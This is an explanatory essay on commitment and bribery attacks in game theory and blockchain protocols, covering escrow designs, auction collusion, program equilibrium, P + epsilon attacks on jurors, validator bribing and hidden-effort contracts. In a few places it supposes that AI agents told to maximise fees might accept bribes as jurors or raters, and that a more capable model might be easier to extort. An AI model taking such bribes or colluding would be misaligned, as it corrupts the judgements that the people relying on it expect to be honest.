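A game can be safe against one contract and fail against two. Landis and Schwartzbach give an example with three players, here called Alder, Birch and Elm. Alder decides whether Birch or Elm will choose the outcome. Elm can choose outcome 1 or 2, and Birch can choose 3 or 4. The numbers below only rank the outcomes, with 3 as the best:

| Outcome | Chosen by | Alder | Birch | Elm |
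|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elm | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Elm | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Birch | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Birch | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Without contracts, Elm would choose outcome 2 and Birch would choose outcome 3, so Alder lets Birch decide and they get outcome 3. No single contract changes this. But if Alder and then Birch can deploy contracts, Alder can announce that it will let Elm decide unless Birch commits to outcome 4. Birch commits to outcome 4 because Elm's choice, outcome 2, is the worst one for Birch. Alder gets its best outcome, and Elm, which did nothing, gets its worst.

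Elm can stop this by signing a contract before the others do that commits it to choosing 1 instead of 2 if Alder makes that threat. Birch would then rather have outcome 1 than give in. The threat would therefore leave Alder worse off than outcome 3, so Alder drops it.

If Elm commits last, it can't undo the attack. Once the others have committed, Elm would actually have to choose outcome 1 over outcome 2, and it has no reason to. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that a contract added in last place never undoes an attack, so a game resilient to *k* contracts is also resilient to fewer. A designer who proves a protocol safe when everybody can deploy contracts therefore doesn't need a separate proof for when only some can.

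### Two escrow designs, one of them resilient

Landis and Schwartzbach applied their test to two published designs for blockchain escrow contracts. Both designs come with a proof that honest behaviour is the best strategy.

The first design, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, suits digital goods. The seller publishes a hash of the file and pays a deposit into the contract. The buyer pays in the price plus an equal deposit. The seller then submits the file, and the buyer accepts or disputes it. If the buyer disputes it, the contract compares the file's hash with the published one, and whichever side was wrong loses its deposit.

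Say the finished Polish manual is worth €500 to the manufacturer, the price is €350 and each deposit is €50. Leaving out the cost of the translation, which the firm has already done, the results are:

| The firm sends | The manufacturer | Manufacturer's gain | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right file | Accepts | €150 | €350 |
| The right file | Disputes | €100 | €350 |
| The wrong file | Accepts | −€350 | €350 |
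| The wrong file | Disputes | €0 | −€50 |

Without side contracts, the manufacturer accepts a right file and disputes a wrong one, so the firm sends the right one.

The firm can now deploy a side contract that sends the wrong file unless the manufacturer first commits to disputing the right one. If the manufacturer refuses, it gets €0. It therefore complies, because it then receives a file worth €500 and still gains €100 after disputing the file falsely and losing its deposit.

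The attack works only if the manufacturer can also deploy a contract. Once the right file had arrived, the manufacturer would want to accept it, so the firm has to make the manufacturer commit beforehand. A buyer is safe from this threat if it cannot bind itself or if it commits first.

The firm gains nothing from this, since it receives €350 whether the manufacturer accepts or disputes. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that players are "weakly malicious", meaning that a seller hurts the buyer when doing so is free, which is a weak motive for a real business. The firm is also taking a risk. If the manual were worth only €380 to the manufacturer, the manufacturer would lose €20 by complying and would refuse. The firm's own program would then send the wrong file and cost the firm €50. The example is better evidence that the security proof has a gap than that such a crime is likely.

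A deposit larger than the buyer's profit, here €150, would stop the attack in this simplified version. But the original design also lets the parties submit meaningless data, so the seller can make an equivalent threat whatever the size of the deposit.

The second design, by Schwartzbach, uses an arbitrator instead of a hash. The buyer pays the price into escrow, and the seller delivers privately. A buyer who disputes the delivery adds a deposit. The seller can then either give up or add its own deposit and call in the arbitrator, who gives the winner the price plus one deposit. The arbitrator makes a mistake with probability below one half.

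With deposits of €350 and an arbitrator who is wrong 10% of the time, forcing a false dispute would give the firm 0.9 × €350 − 0.1 × €350 = €280 on average. The firm has no reason to do this, because it gets €70 more from a normal sale. The manufacturer wouldn't comply anyway, because a false dispute would leave it with €500 − 0.9 × €700 = −€130 on average. The worst the firm can threaten is to send the wrong file and contest the dispute, which would cost the manufacturer only 0.1 × €700 = €70 on average.

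Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this design is fully resilient. The risk that the arbitrator will make a mistake deters the seller from attacking. An infallible arbitrator would always side with the seller in a false dispute, so the seller could force one at no cost.

### Auction items for almost nothing

Side contracts can do much more damage in auctions. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) consider a sale of several identical items to bidders who each want one and know roughly what the others would pay.

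Suppose a seller auctions two separate hours of computer time. An hour is worth €10 to Alder, €7 to Birch and €4 to Elm, and each winner pays its own bid. Alder and Birch only have to outbid Elm, so each bids just over €4, and the seller earns about €8.

Alder now deploys a contract under which it will bid two cents if Birch and Elm commit to bidding one cent each, and just over €4 as usual if they don't. If they agree, Alder gets one hour for two cents, and the auction picks the winner of the other hour at random because the remaining bids are tied. Birch and Elm both agree because they expect to gain more than in the ordinary auction. Birch has an even chance of an hour worth €7, or €3.50 on average, compared with €3 otherwise. Elm expects to gain €2 instead of nothing.

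Elm can lead the attack too. It threatens to bid just over €7 unless the others agree to the one-cent lottery. Carrying out this threat would mean paying €7 for an hour worth €4, so nobody would believe it without a contract. With one, Birch would be shut out and Alder would have to pay more than €7, so both give in. Ignoring the odd cents, the average results are:

| | Ordinary auction | Alder leads | Elm leads |
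|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's gain | €6 | €10 | €5 |
| Birch's gain | €3 | €3.50 | €3.50 |
| Elm's gain | €0 | €2 | €4 |
| Seller's revenue | €8 | €0 | €0 |

The seller pays for nearly all of this, though Alder also loses when Elm leads. The lottery also wastes value, because the ordinary auction creates €17 by giving the hours to the two firms that want them most, while the attacks create €15.50 and €12.50 on average.

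Birch can't lead an attack here, because the most it can usefully threaten is its normal bid of just over €4, and Alder prefers the ordinary auction to an even chance of winning.

In the general case there are *n* bidders and *m* items. The leader promises items to *k* bidders, including itself, and the rest enter a lottery for the remaining *m* − *k*. A bidder with value *v* who could win in the ordinary auction at price *p* prefers the lottery if

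*v* × (*m* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*) > *v* − *p*, which simplifies to *v*/*p* < (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *m*).

In the attack led by Alder, the right-hand side is 2 and Birch's ratio is 7/4. The attack fails if a bidder in the lottery has a value far above the going price, so the leader reserves some items for the bidders with the highest values. Reserving items also accounts for bidders who don't know about the attack and bid normally.

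Landis and Schwartzbach state that in large auctions the attack almost always works when values are uniformly distributed and there are up to 53% more bidders than items. That claim seems too strong. If values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average values lie on the boundary of the condition, so for any fixed *k* it holds only about half the time. The proof raises a quantity to the power *n*, but the lemma it uses has a smaller exponent. In the three-bidder case, the chance is exactly one half when Alder leads, because Elm's value is equally likely to be anywhere below Birch's and has to be more than half of it. An attacker who can see the values and adjust *k* would do better.

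They also prove a version for the Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The limit depends on the distribution's shape and is at most 69% more bidders than items. The objection to the uniform case doesn't apply here, because Pareto values have a minimum above zero.

A second-price auction is no safer. Truthful bidding is optimal when the others' bids are fixed, but with side contracts their bids depend on which contract a bidder deploys, so bidding honestly can raise the price from one cent to €4.

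### Blockchain fees

Blockchains sell space in each block by a similar auction, which is why Landis and Schwartzbach chose this example. Since 2021 Ethereum has charged each transaction a base fee, which the network destroys, and users can add a tip for whoever produces the block. The attack would nearly eliminate the tips but not the base fee.

However, the block producer could leave the attackers' contracts out, since they have to go on a blockchain and the producer decides what goes into its blocks. In a description of a later research grant, Landis and Schwartzbach conceded that this effectively gives the producer the first move. They expected that deploying the contracts on a second blockchain instead would give the producer even more power.

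Landis and Schwartzbach's follow-up paper (2024) describes such a reversal, in which the next block producer could use commitments to charge users monopoly prices. Normally, a user who finds one producer too greedy can wait for the next. *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, their less technical post, explains how a contract removes that alternative. The first producer demands that later ones commit to excluding certain transactions. If they refuse, it will offer users space without the extra charges, leaving the later producers with less to collect. Users whom every later producer would exclude have to pay what the first one asks.

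### Programs that cooperate by reading each other

Program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a more attractive use of the same abilities. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the others' code before acting.

For example, suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each own a glossary worth €3 to the other, and sharing it costs the owner €1. If both share, each gains €2. But whatever the other does, each firm saves €1 by not sharing, so in the ordinary game neither shares and both gain nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

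Now both firms submit a program that shares only if the other program is an exact copy of it. The programs match, so both firms share. If Birch submits anything else, Alder's program withholds Alder's glossary and Birch gains nothing, so neither firm wants to switch. They cooperate in a single encounter, without a court to enforce the deal or reputations at stake.

The method doesn't favour fair outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In one such outcome, Alder always shares and Birch shares 40% of the time, so Alder gains €0.20 on average and Birch gains €2.60. Alder still has no reason to submit a different program, because it would gain nothing if it did.

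Both disaster-free outcomes of the coin game are also program equilibria. In one, the owner submits a program that keeps the coin, and the threatener's program accepts this. In the other, the threatener submits a program that punishes the owner unless the owner hands over the coin, and the owner's best response is a program that does so. Players who can use programs to commit to sharing if the other player shares can also use them to commit to punishing a player who doesn't pay.

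Matching exact copies is also fragile. Two programs that differ only in their variable names would refuse to cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that run each other instead of comparing text, so that programs that behave the same way get the same treatment. Two programs that each run the other could go on forever, but giving each a small random chance of cooperating without running the other ends the loop. The paper mentions AI agents as one possible application. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, its instructions and whatever it has just read, so a firm that wants its commitment to be believed would probably do better to leave the decision to a short, fixed program.

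Firms made conditional commitments long before blockchains. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers that promise to match any competitor's price. If two translation firms charge €400 and each promises to match the other, neither can win business by cutting its price to €350, because the other's price falls automatically. Earlier research cited in the paper shows that such promises can make the monopoly price each seller's best choice.

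### The advantage of committing first

In Tennenholtz's model the players submit their programs at the same time, and the theory allows many outcomes without predicting which will happen. If the players submit in a fixed order instead, the result is usually the outcome that favours whoever goes first. If Birch publishes a program that shares 40% of the time on condition that Alder always shares, Alder's best reply is to accept €0.20. If Alder publishes first, it can make Birch the same offer.

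The coin's owner can also protect itself by being first to deploy a contract, one that keeps the coin whatever happens. The threatener would then only commit itself to a payoff of −1 by deploying its own. Anyone who worries about extortion therefore has reason to commit early to ignoring threats. But if both sides rush to deploy before seeing the other's contract, the owner's program keeps the coin, the threatener's program punishes the owner, and both lose.

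A protocol that lets agents deploy contracts therefore needs a rule about who may commit when, and an attacker shouldn't be able to determine the order by having a faster connection. A random order would be fairer, but it wouldn't remove the attack. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient only if side contracts don't change its outcome, whatever the order.

### Obstacles in practice

These results are theorems about ideal players, and the papers don't test them on AI agents. *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks* says that nobody can credibly carry out the attacks today, because a user on Ethereum has to fix the tip when sending a transaction and can't make it depend on another contract. It is also very hard for one contract to detect whether another exists, let alone what it does.

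Some of these limits could disappear. No program can work out how every other program will behave, but an attacker can get around this by writing the contract it wants the victim to deploy and comparing hashes to check that the victim has deployed that exact code. This means extortion can rely on the same exact-copy test as Tennenholtz's cooperative programs. Landis and Schwartzbach note that reputation or staked money could serve as the commitment instead of a blockchain, and that the attacks may help to predict how advanced AI systems with internet access will behave.

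In the models, the cost of running a contract is negligible. This assumption is reasonable for a €350 translation but not for a one-cent glossary query, where a few cents in network fees would wipe out any gain.

The target of a threat also has to know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but keeps it secret, so it deters nobody. An agent that never inspects side contracts is hard to blackmail, but a contract that is already running could still punish it. Some threats cost the attacker little when they go unnoticed. When Alder leads the auction attack and nobody responds, its contract places the normal bid. Elm's contract, by contrast, would buy an hour at a loss.

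The attacker also needs to know what its victim stands to gain. The auction paper assumes that bidders know each other's values, which they can estimate from earlier fees on a busy blockchain. Estimating what one manufacturer would pay for one manual is much harder, unless its agent reveals the figure while bargaining. Not knowing the victim's attitude to risk makes the calculation harder still. A cautious Birch might prefer a guaranteed €3 to an even chance of €7, and the lottery would then fail.

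*Smart Contract Commitment Attacks* ends with the fear that the problem is "inherently 'unfixable'", because the attacks are too powerful to rule out systematically. The arbitrated escrow gives reason for more optimism about individual protocols. It removes the seller's motive to attack and the buyer's reason to give in, and designers can check a two-party protocol of that size for the same weakness before anyone uses it.

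## Threats and bribes made by conditional payment

A threat can be a promise to pay the person threatened, rather than to harm them. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) shows how someone outside a game can use such a promise to make a player hand over money when the promise is binding, as a smart contract could make it.

### Paying to avoid a gift

Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Before they play, an outsider makes Row an offer that nobody can withdraw: pay me €3, or I'll give you €2 whenever you play Top. Column sees Row's answer. In each cell below, Row's result comes first:

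| Moves | Ordinary game | Row pays | Row refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | €4, €14 | €1, €14 | €6, €14 |
| Top, Right | €9, €13 | €6, €13 | €11, €13 |
| Bottom, Left | €5, €6 | €2, €6 | €5, €6 |
| Bottom, Right | €10, €10 | €7, €10 | €10, €10 |

In the ordinary game, Row earns €1 more from Bottom than from Top whatever Column does. Column's best reply to Bottom is Right, so each gets €10. If Row pays the outsider €3, it still plays Bottom and ends with €7. If Row refuses, the €2 the outsider promised for playing Top makes Top worth €1 more than Bottom. Column expects Row to play Top and switches to Left, which leaves Row with €6, including the €2. Row therefore pays in the subgame perfect equilibrium, and the outsider earns €3 without spending anything.

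The gift hurts Row because Column can no longer count on Row to play Bottom. Row could avoid this harm by committing to Bottom with its own side contract.

Write *a*(TL) for Row's payoff from Top and Left in the ordinary game, *b*(TL) for Column's, and so on, with *f* for the fee and *g* for the gift. The threat works under four conditions:

1. *a*(TR) + *g* > *a*(BR) > *a*(TR). If Column plays Right, the gift makes Row switch from Bottom to Top.
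2. *b*(TL) > *b*(TR). Column answers Top with Left.
3. *a*(TL) + *g* ≥ *a*(BL). Row has no reason to go back to Bottom after Column switches.
4. *a*(BR) − *f* > *a*(TL) + *g*. Row does better by paying the fee.

Here the gift must be more than €1, and the fee must be less than €6 minus the gift. With a gift of €1.01, the fee could be almost €5.

Column can make the same offer itself with less risk. Column ends with €13 if Row pays and €12 if Row refuses, both better than the original €10. An outsider who makes the offer loses €2 if Row refuses.

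### Counter-offers and a second manipulator

Row can refuse and promise Column €2 for playing Right. If Row then plays Top, Column plays Right, because that pays €15 rather than €14. Row collects the outsider's €2, passes it on to Column and ends with €9. A promise of just over €1 would also work and leave Row with almost €10.

A second manipulator can extort the first. She demands €2 from him and threatens that otherwise she will pay Column €2 for playing Right if Row refuses his offer. Row would then refuse and get €11, and the first manipulator would lose €2. He is better off paying her and keeping €1 of the €3 from Row.

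### Learning agents that refuse to pay

Ramírez and colleagues also simulated players that learn by trial and error. The players first gave every option the same weight, then shifted weight toward those that paid well. With the original offer, Row learned to refuse and play Top, and Column learned to answer with Left. Row got €6 instead of €7, and the outsider lost €2.

This happens because Column starts out as likely to play Left as Right, whatever Row has answered. Refusing and playing Top then earns Row €8.50 on average, while paying and playing Bottom earns €4.50, so Row stops paying before Column has learned to answer a payment with Right. After that, how Column would respond to a payment no longer affects its results, so it has no reason to improve that response.

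The learners did reach the predicted result when Row made its counter-offer and when the second manipulator carried out her threat. In theory, Row should also refuse in both cases.

The simulations used simple algorithms that play the same game many times, and didn't include language models. A language model can read the offer once and work out that paying is the better choice, so a more capable agent might be easier to extort.

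### Promises that never fall due

The outsider in that example wanted a fee. In *K-Implementation*, a theory first presented in 2003, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) ask what it costs an outsider to bring about a particular outcome. The outsider can't change the rules or punish anyone, but it can see what the players do and make promises they believe.

In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service. An agent gets 6 from using the fast service alone or 4 from using the slow one alone. If both choose the same service, each gets half that amount. The outsider promises the first agent 10 if both choose fast, and the second agent 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now the first agent's best choice whatever the second does, and slow is the second agent's best choice whatever the first does. They choose different services, so the outsider owes nothing.

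For a finite game, the lowest cost of implementing an outcome *z* is

*k*(*z*) = the sum over all players *i* of max [*U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*)],

where *U*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, *x*ᵢ can be any of its options and *z*₋ᵢ is what the others do in *z*. The outsider has to pay each player whatever that player could gain by being the only one to deviate. Making Row and Column play Top and Left would cost €1, because Row could gain €1 by switching to Bottom and Column couldn't gain anything. An outcome is free to implement exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. *Game Implementation* (2022) extends the result to sets of outcomes. A set is free if no player gains by leaving its part of the set while the others stay in theirs.

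This is a problem for the second-price auction. In the earlier example, an hour of computer time is worth €10 to Alder and €6 to Birch, and there is an odd Nash equilibrium in which Alder bids nothing and Birch bids €11. Suppose an outsider promises each firm €10 for making its bid in that equilibrium, payable only if the other firm doesn't make its own.

Each of these bids was already the best reply to the other, and the promise of €10 makes each best whatever the other firm does. If Birch bids anything else, the promised €10 is at least as much as Alder could gain by winning. If Alder bids anything else, the €10 covers any loss Birch makes by overpaying. Birch therefore wins, the seller earns nothing and the outsider pays nothing.

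Agents that learn from experience are more expensive to influence, because they respond to money they have actually received. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) proves that no fixed total budget can steer such agents for an unlimited number of rounds, although the average payment per round can shrink toward zero. For simple games repeated *T* times, the paper's method keeps the average payment within a limit proportional to *T*^(−1/4). With 16 times as many rounds, that limit halves and the limit on the total rises eightfold. The method is meant to lead agents to good equilibria, but the same payments could lead them to bad ones.

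### The P + epsilon attack

Some blockchain courts and data feeds pay voters for agreeing with the majority. A voter who expects the others to vote honestly earns most by doing the same. But a unanimous false vote is also a Nash equilibrium, because a lone honest voter would miss the reward. Monderer and Tennenholtz's theorem implies that an outsider can bring about that false vote without paying anything.

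Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes how, and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The system pays *P* to everyone who votes with the majority. The attacker promises *P* + ε, where ε is a small extra amount, to everyone who votes falsely if the truth wins:

| A voter's choice | The truth wins | The false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote truthfully | *P* | 0 |
| Vote falsely, without the bribe | 0 | *P* |
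| Vote falsely, with the bribe | *P* + ε | *P* |

Suppose the Polish manual is gibberish, and the manufacturer takes the translation firm to a court that pays each of three jurors €5 for voting with the majority. The firm locks money in a smart contract that will pay €6 to any juror who votes for the firm if the firm loses. Jurors now earn more by voting for the firm than for the manufacturer, whichever side wins: €6 rather than €5 if the manufacturer wins, and €5 rather than nothing if the firm wins. All three vote for the firm, which gets its money back. The firm risked at most €6, because it could lose only if no more than one juror voted for it.

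The one exception is a juror who knows that the other two are split, and who therefore decides the case and gets €5 either way. A voter with several votes could do even better by splitting them so that the attacker narrowly loses and has to pay.

The attack could also work on a data feed that reports whether a server was running, or on a panel of AI raters that a marketplace pays for agreeing with one another.

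### Bribes offered to real jurors

The arbitration service Kleros saw several such attacks in a pilot where jurors decided whether submitted pictures showed a "doge", the dog from an internet joke. Attackers submitted pictures of cats and used smart contracts to guarantee the bribes. According to Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*, jurors cast 163 votes in rounds where the bribe was guaranteed. The theory predicts that nearly all of these votes would go to the attackers, but only about a fifth did.

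The attackers won a few early rounds with panels of three. In one of these cases, a member of the community appealed to a new panel that was not offered a bribe, and the cat lost 14–0. The longest case went to six rounds and ended 24–98.

In that case, the attacker promised to pay only the jurors in whichever round turned out to be the last. In rounds three to five, jurors couldn't be sure of the bribe, yet 30 of 99 votes went to the attacker. In the sixth round, they knew no further appeal was possible, but only 24 of 122 votes went to the attacker. The more certain bribe should have won a larger share of votes, so most jurors probably weren't calculating their best reply.

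The vote counts overstate the strength of this evidence, because the jurors' deposits came from only 49 addresses. Of the ten jurors who voted at least twice on these bribes, eight either accepted every time or refused every time. Kleros suggests that many jurors wanted the project to succeed, found the bribe too small, or didn't think it worth the effort to understand the offer and check the attacker's code.

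AI jurors would find the offer and the code much easier to read. An agent told to maximise its fees might accept every time, while one trained well to judge honestly might refuse. Copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so adding more of them to a panel would give little protection.

### Larger deposits and secret votes

A court can require jurors to put down a deposit and take it from those who vote against the final ruling. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) designs such a court for the Solana blockchain. In an example dispute over 2,000 USDC (a digital dollar), each of three jurors earns a fee of 5 USDC and can lose 200. The possible loss raises the bribe an attacker must promise each juror from just over 5 USDC to more than 205, but the attacker still pays nothing if the attack succeeds.

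Deposits deter bribery more when verdicts can be appealed. If every juror but one takes the bribe and a later panel overturns the verdict, the one honest juror collects all the others' deposits. To outbid that, the attacker has to promise each of *M* jurors more than (*M* − 1)*d*, where *d* is the deposit per juror, and therefore lock up roughly *M*(*M* − 1)*d*. With deposits of €200, that comes to €1,200 for three jurors and €186,000 for 31. The attacker can avoid this by bribing only the last round, as in the doge case, because no later panel can overturn that verdict. A failed attack on a final panel of 31 would cost about €3,100, since at most 15 jurors could vote for the losing side.

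The currency of the deposits also matters. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, study bribes to the parties that maintain a blockchain. They find that confiscating deposits can make honest behaviour an equilibrium, but an equilibrium in which everyone takes the bribe can survive. That second equilibrium becomes cheaper to maintain the more the attack lowers the price of the blockchain's token. Schuh counts a price collapse as a deterrent, because an attacker who bought the court's tokens would lose money. A briber who holds no tokens would not take that loss, and the bribed parties lose little by forfeiting deposits in a worthless token.

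Accord's jurors seal their votes with cryptographic commitments, like the bidders in Ferreira and Weinberg's auction. This stops them from copying one another, but it doesn't prevent bribery. A juror can privately show a briber the vote and the random number that sealed it, and anyone can check these against the public record. A P + epsilon contract doesn't need this proof, because it pays after the jurors have opened their votes.

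*ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022) proposes a design for reversible payments that hides the judges' identities until all of them have voted. It concedes that bribery would still be possible. A briber could publicly offer a bribe to any judge who votes a certain way, without knowing the judges' names.

An attacker who can buy enough votes doesn't need to bribe voters. In March 2025, according to Schuh, someone with about 25% of the voting power in the data service UMA changed the result of a $7 million market on the betting site Polymarket. UMA counts every token as a vote, whereas Accord draws jurors at random in proportion to their deposits. Someone with 25% of the deposits would hold a majority on a three-juror panel about 16% of the time and on a 31-juror panel well under 1% of the time.

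### Appeals and counter-bribes

Accord lets the losing side appeal from 3 jurors to 7, then 15, then 31. If the victim appeals every time, a briber who pays jurors outright has to buy a majority of each panel, which takes 2, 4, 8 and 16 jurors, or 30 in total. At €205 each, this costs €6,150, far more than the dispute in Schuh's example is worth. A P + epsilon attacker must be able to promise such sums, but pays none of them if the final panel votes the way the attacker wants.

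Appeals protect small contracts less well. At €5 per juror, the manufacturer would need €545 to pay for all three appeals. It would get €265 back at the end, but the other €280 is most of what the €350 translation cost it. The firm could also offer the manufacturer a little money not to appeal, a gap that Schuh acknowledges.

The manufacturer could instead promise its own bribe to jurors who vote for it and lose. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, analyses the resulting bidding war. Only the losing side pays, and it may owe bribes to almost half the voters. Honest voters give the truthful side an initial advantage, but otherwise the side that can lock up more money is favoured. Jurors now earn most by voting for the losing side, so the result is hard to predict.

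A reply to the post points out that something similar happened in Mesa Petroleum's takeover battle with Unocal. In 1985 Mesa offered Unocal's shareholders $54 a share in cash for enough shares to give it control, and less attractive securities for the rest. Shareholders who expected the bid to succeed had reason to sell quickly. Unocal responded by promising that, if Mesa gained control, it would pay $72 a share, in debt, to those who hadn't sold. Shareholders who expected Mesa to succeed then had reason to keep their shares.

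Voters could also try to exploit the attacker by arranging for the truth to win 51–49, so that almost half of them collect the bribe. Buterin shows that this fails if the bribe is large enough, because each voter in the 51% then gains by joining the 49%, and the false answer wins. The forum reply describes a more promising version, in which the majority shares a fixed reward and the case can go to appeal. Jurors may then vote honestly to force another round, hoping the attacker will run out of money and have to pay those who took the bribe.

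### Paying the blockchain's validators

A briber can pay the parties that run the blockchain instead of the jurors. Ethereum relies on validators, who deposit at least 32 ETH (its currency) and vote on which blocks to accept. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, wrote and published working contracts for bribing validators.

One contract described by Soóki-Tóth and colleagues buys validators' votes to replace a recent block. The bribes total less than 0.09 ETH (about $334) because a validator earns very little from each vote. But the briber must have the right to propose two blocks in a row and find enough validators willing to sell. By the paper's formula, a briber with 20% of the deposits needs the holders of about 42% of the remaining deposits to take part. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues assume validators are willing to sell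 and don't measure whether they are.

Another contract pays validators to leave, which increases the briber's share of the votes. The paper puts the price at 9.23 ETH per validator, roughly $41,000, and calls this affordable for a motivated attacker. But in its example, raising the largest group's share from 23.9% to 33% would require 317,982 validators to leave and would cost about $13 billion. Validators could also take the money and rejoin under new names.

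Having many small validators doesn't necessarily protect against bribery. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, shows that many small validators can be bribed for less than a few large ones, because each one's choice hardly affects whether the attack succeeds and others bear most of the damage. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest paying validators more for honest work and rewarding those who report bribes.

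The main danger for an escrow contract is a missed deadline. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) describes timelock bribing, in which an attacker pays validators to leave out certain transactions until a time limit passes. If an escrow pays the translation firm unless the manufacturer objects in time, the firm could try to bribe validators to leave out the objection. The bribe fails if any block before the deadline includes the objection. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a ten-minute limit gives the manufacturer about 50 chances and a 72-hour limit gives it about 21,600.

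## Gaming a payment rule after the contract is signed

A translation firm can negotiate honestly, deliver on time and collect its €350 from an escrow contract that nobody has attacked, and still do as little work as the payment rule allows. The manufacturer sees the finished file but not whether anyone proofread it. Economists call this problem moral hazard. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) cites studies of human workers in which tying pay to results improved work quality. It also points out that contract theory helps people choose a payment rule, whereas smart contracts only carry one out.

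### Paying for results when effort is hidden

In the hidden-action model, the principal offers a contract and the agent then chooses an action. Each action has a cost to the agent and leads to each possible outcome with a known probability. The payment can depend only on the outcome. Dütting and colleagues use an example with three actions and three outcomes, which could describe one page of the Polish manual:

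| The firm's action | Cost to the firm | Chance of a useless page (worth €0) | Chance of a rough page (worth €1) | Chance of an excellent page (worth €7) | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends filler text | €0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| Translates quickly | €1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | €4 |
| Translates carefully | €2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | €6 |

Careful work creates the most value, €4 after costs. But if the manufacturer pays a flat fee of any size, the firm earns the most by sending filler text.

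The model also assumes limited liability, so the firm never has to pay the manufacturer. Without this assumption, an easy solution would be for the firm to pay the manufacturer just under €4 in advance for the right to receive the page's full value. The firm would then bear the whole cost of its own carelessness. Many agents can't afford this, although a deposit or insurance can partly make up for it.

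Write *c*ᵢ for the cost of action *i*, *q*ᵢⱼ for the probability that it leads to outcome *j*, and *t*ⱼ for the payment after that outcome. The cheapest contract that makes the firm choose action *i* is the solution to a linear program:

minimise Σⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ*t*ⱼ

subject to Σⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ*t*ⱼ − *c*ᵢ ≥ Σⱼ *q*ₖⱼ*t*ⱼ − *c*ₖ for every other action *k*, and *t*ⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome *j*.

The first line is the average payment. The second requires the firm to earn at least as much from action *i* as from any alternative. The manufacturer solves this program for each action and then picks the action that leaves it the most profit.

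Careful work is at least as profitable for the firm as quick work only if an excellent page pays at least €3 more than a rough one. The cheapest contract that achieves this pays €3 for an excellent page and nothing otherwise. With careful work, the firm earns 5/6 × €3 − €2 = €0.50 on average, and the manufacturer keeps €6 − €2.50 = €3.50. The firm would also earn €0.50 from quick work, and the model assumes that it chooses careful work when the two are equally profitable. In practice, a few extra cents for an excellent page would make careful work more profitable. The manufacturer could get quick work for only €1 per page, but it would then keep €3, so it does better by paying for careful work.

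A more generous contract can produce worse work. If the manufacturer also pays €1 for a rough page, the firm earns €1 from quick work and €0.67 from careful work. The firm therefore switches to quick work, and the manufacturer's profit falls to €2.

No contract can induce an action if a cheaper action, or a cheaper mixture of actions, produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The firm receives the same average payment either way, so it chooses the cheaper option. For example, if quick work costs the firm less than careful work and the buyer's measurements can't distinguish the two, no payment rule will get the firm to work carefully.

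### A shortcut nobody foresaw

The contract is optimal on the assumption that the manufacturer knows everything the firm could do. Dütting and colleagues' example gives the firm three possible actions. Suppose the firm discovers a fourth, using a free translation tool that produces an excellent page one time in five and a useless page otherwise. If the manufacturer pays €3 for an excellent page, the firm earns €0.60 on average by using the tool and €0.50 by working carefully. The firm switches to the tool, and the manufacturer's average profit drops from €3.50 to €0.80.

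A linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the value it produces, can prevent this. With a half share, the firm earns €1 from careful work and €0.70 from the tool, so it keeps working carefully. The manufacturer still makes €3, the most it can make from a linear contract in the original example. A quarter share also gives the manufacturer €3 in that example, where it leads the firm to work quickly. But the firm only breaks even on quick work at that share, so it would switch to the tool and leave the manufacturer with €1.05.

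In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll studied a principal who knows some of the actions an agent can take, but not what others the agent may have. He proved that if the principal judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could produce, some linear contract is at least as good as every other contract.

A linear contract provides a guarantee because the firm can't profit from a shortcut without producing some value for the manufacturer too. Call the firm's share α, and its profit from the best known action *u*. The firm takes a new action with average value *R* and cost *c* only if α*R* − *c* ≥ *u*. Since costs can't be negative, *R* must be at least *u*/α, and the manufacturer's profit is at least

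(1 − α)*u*/α.

With a half share, *u* is €1 and the guarantee is €1. For any share of one half or more, careful work is the firm's best known action, so *u* = 6α − 2 and the guarantee becomes

(1 − α)(6α − 2)/α = 8 − 6α − 2/α.

This is largest when α = 1/√3, or about 57.7%, where it comes to about €1.07. Shares below one half guarantee less than €1.

| Contract | Manufacturer's profit with the three known actions | With the free tool added | Worst case |
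|---|---|---|---|
| €3 for an excellent page | €3.50 | €0.80 | €0.67 |
| 25% share | €3.00 | €1.05 | €0.00 |
| 50% share | €3.00 | €3.00 | €1.00 |
| 57.7% share | €2.54 | €2.54 | €1.07 |

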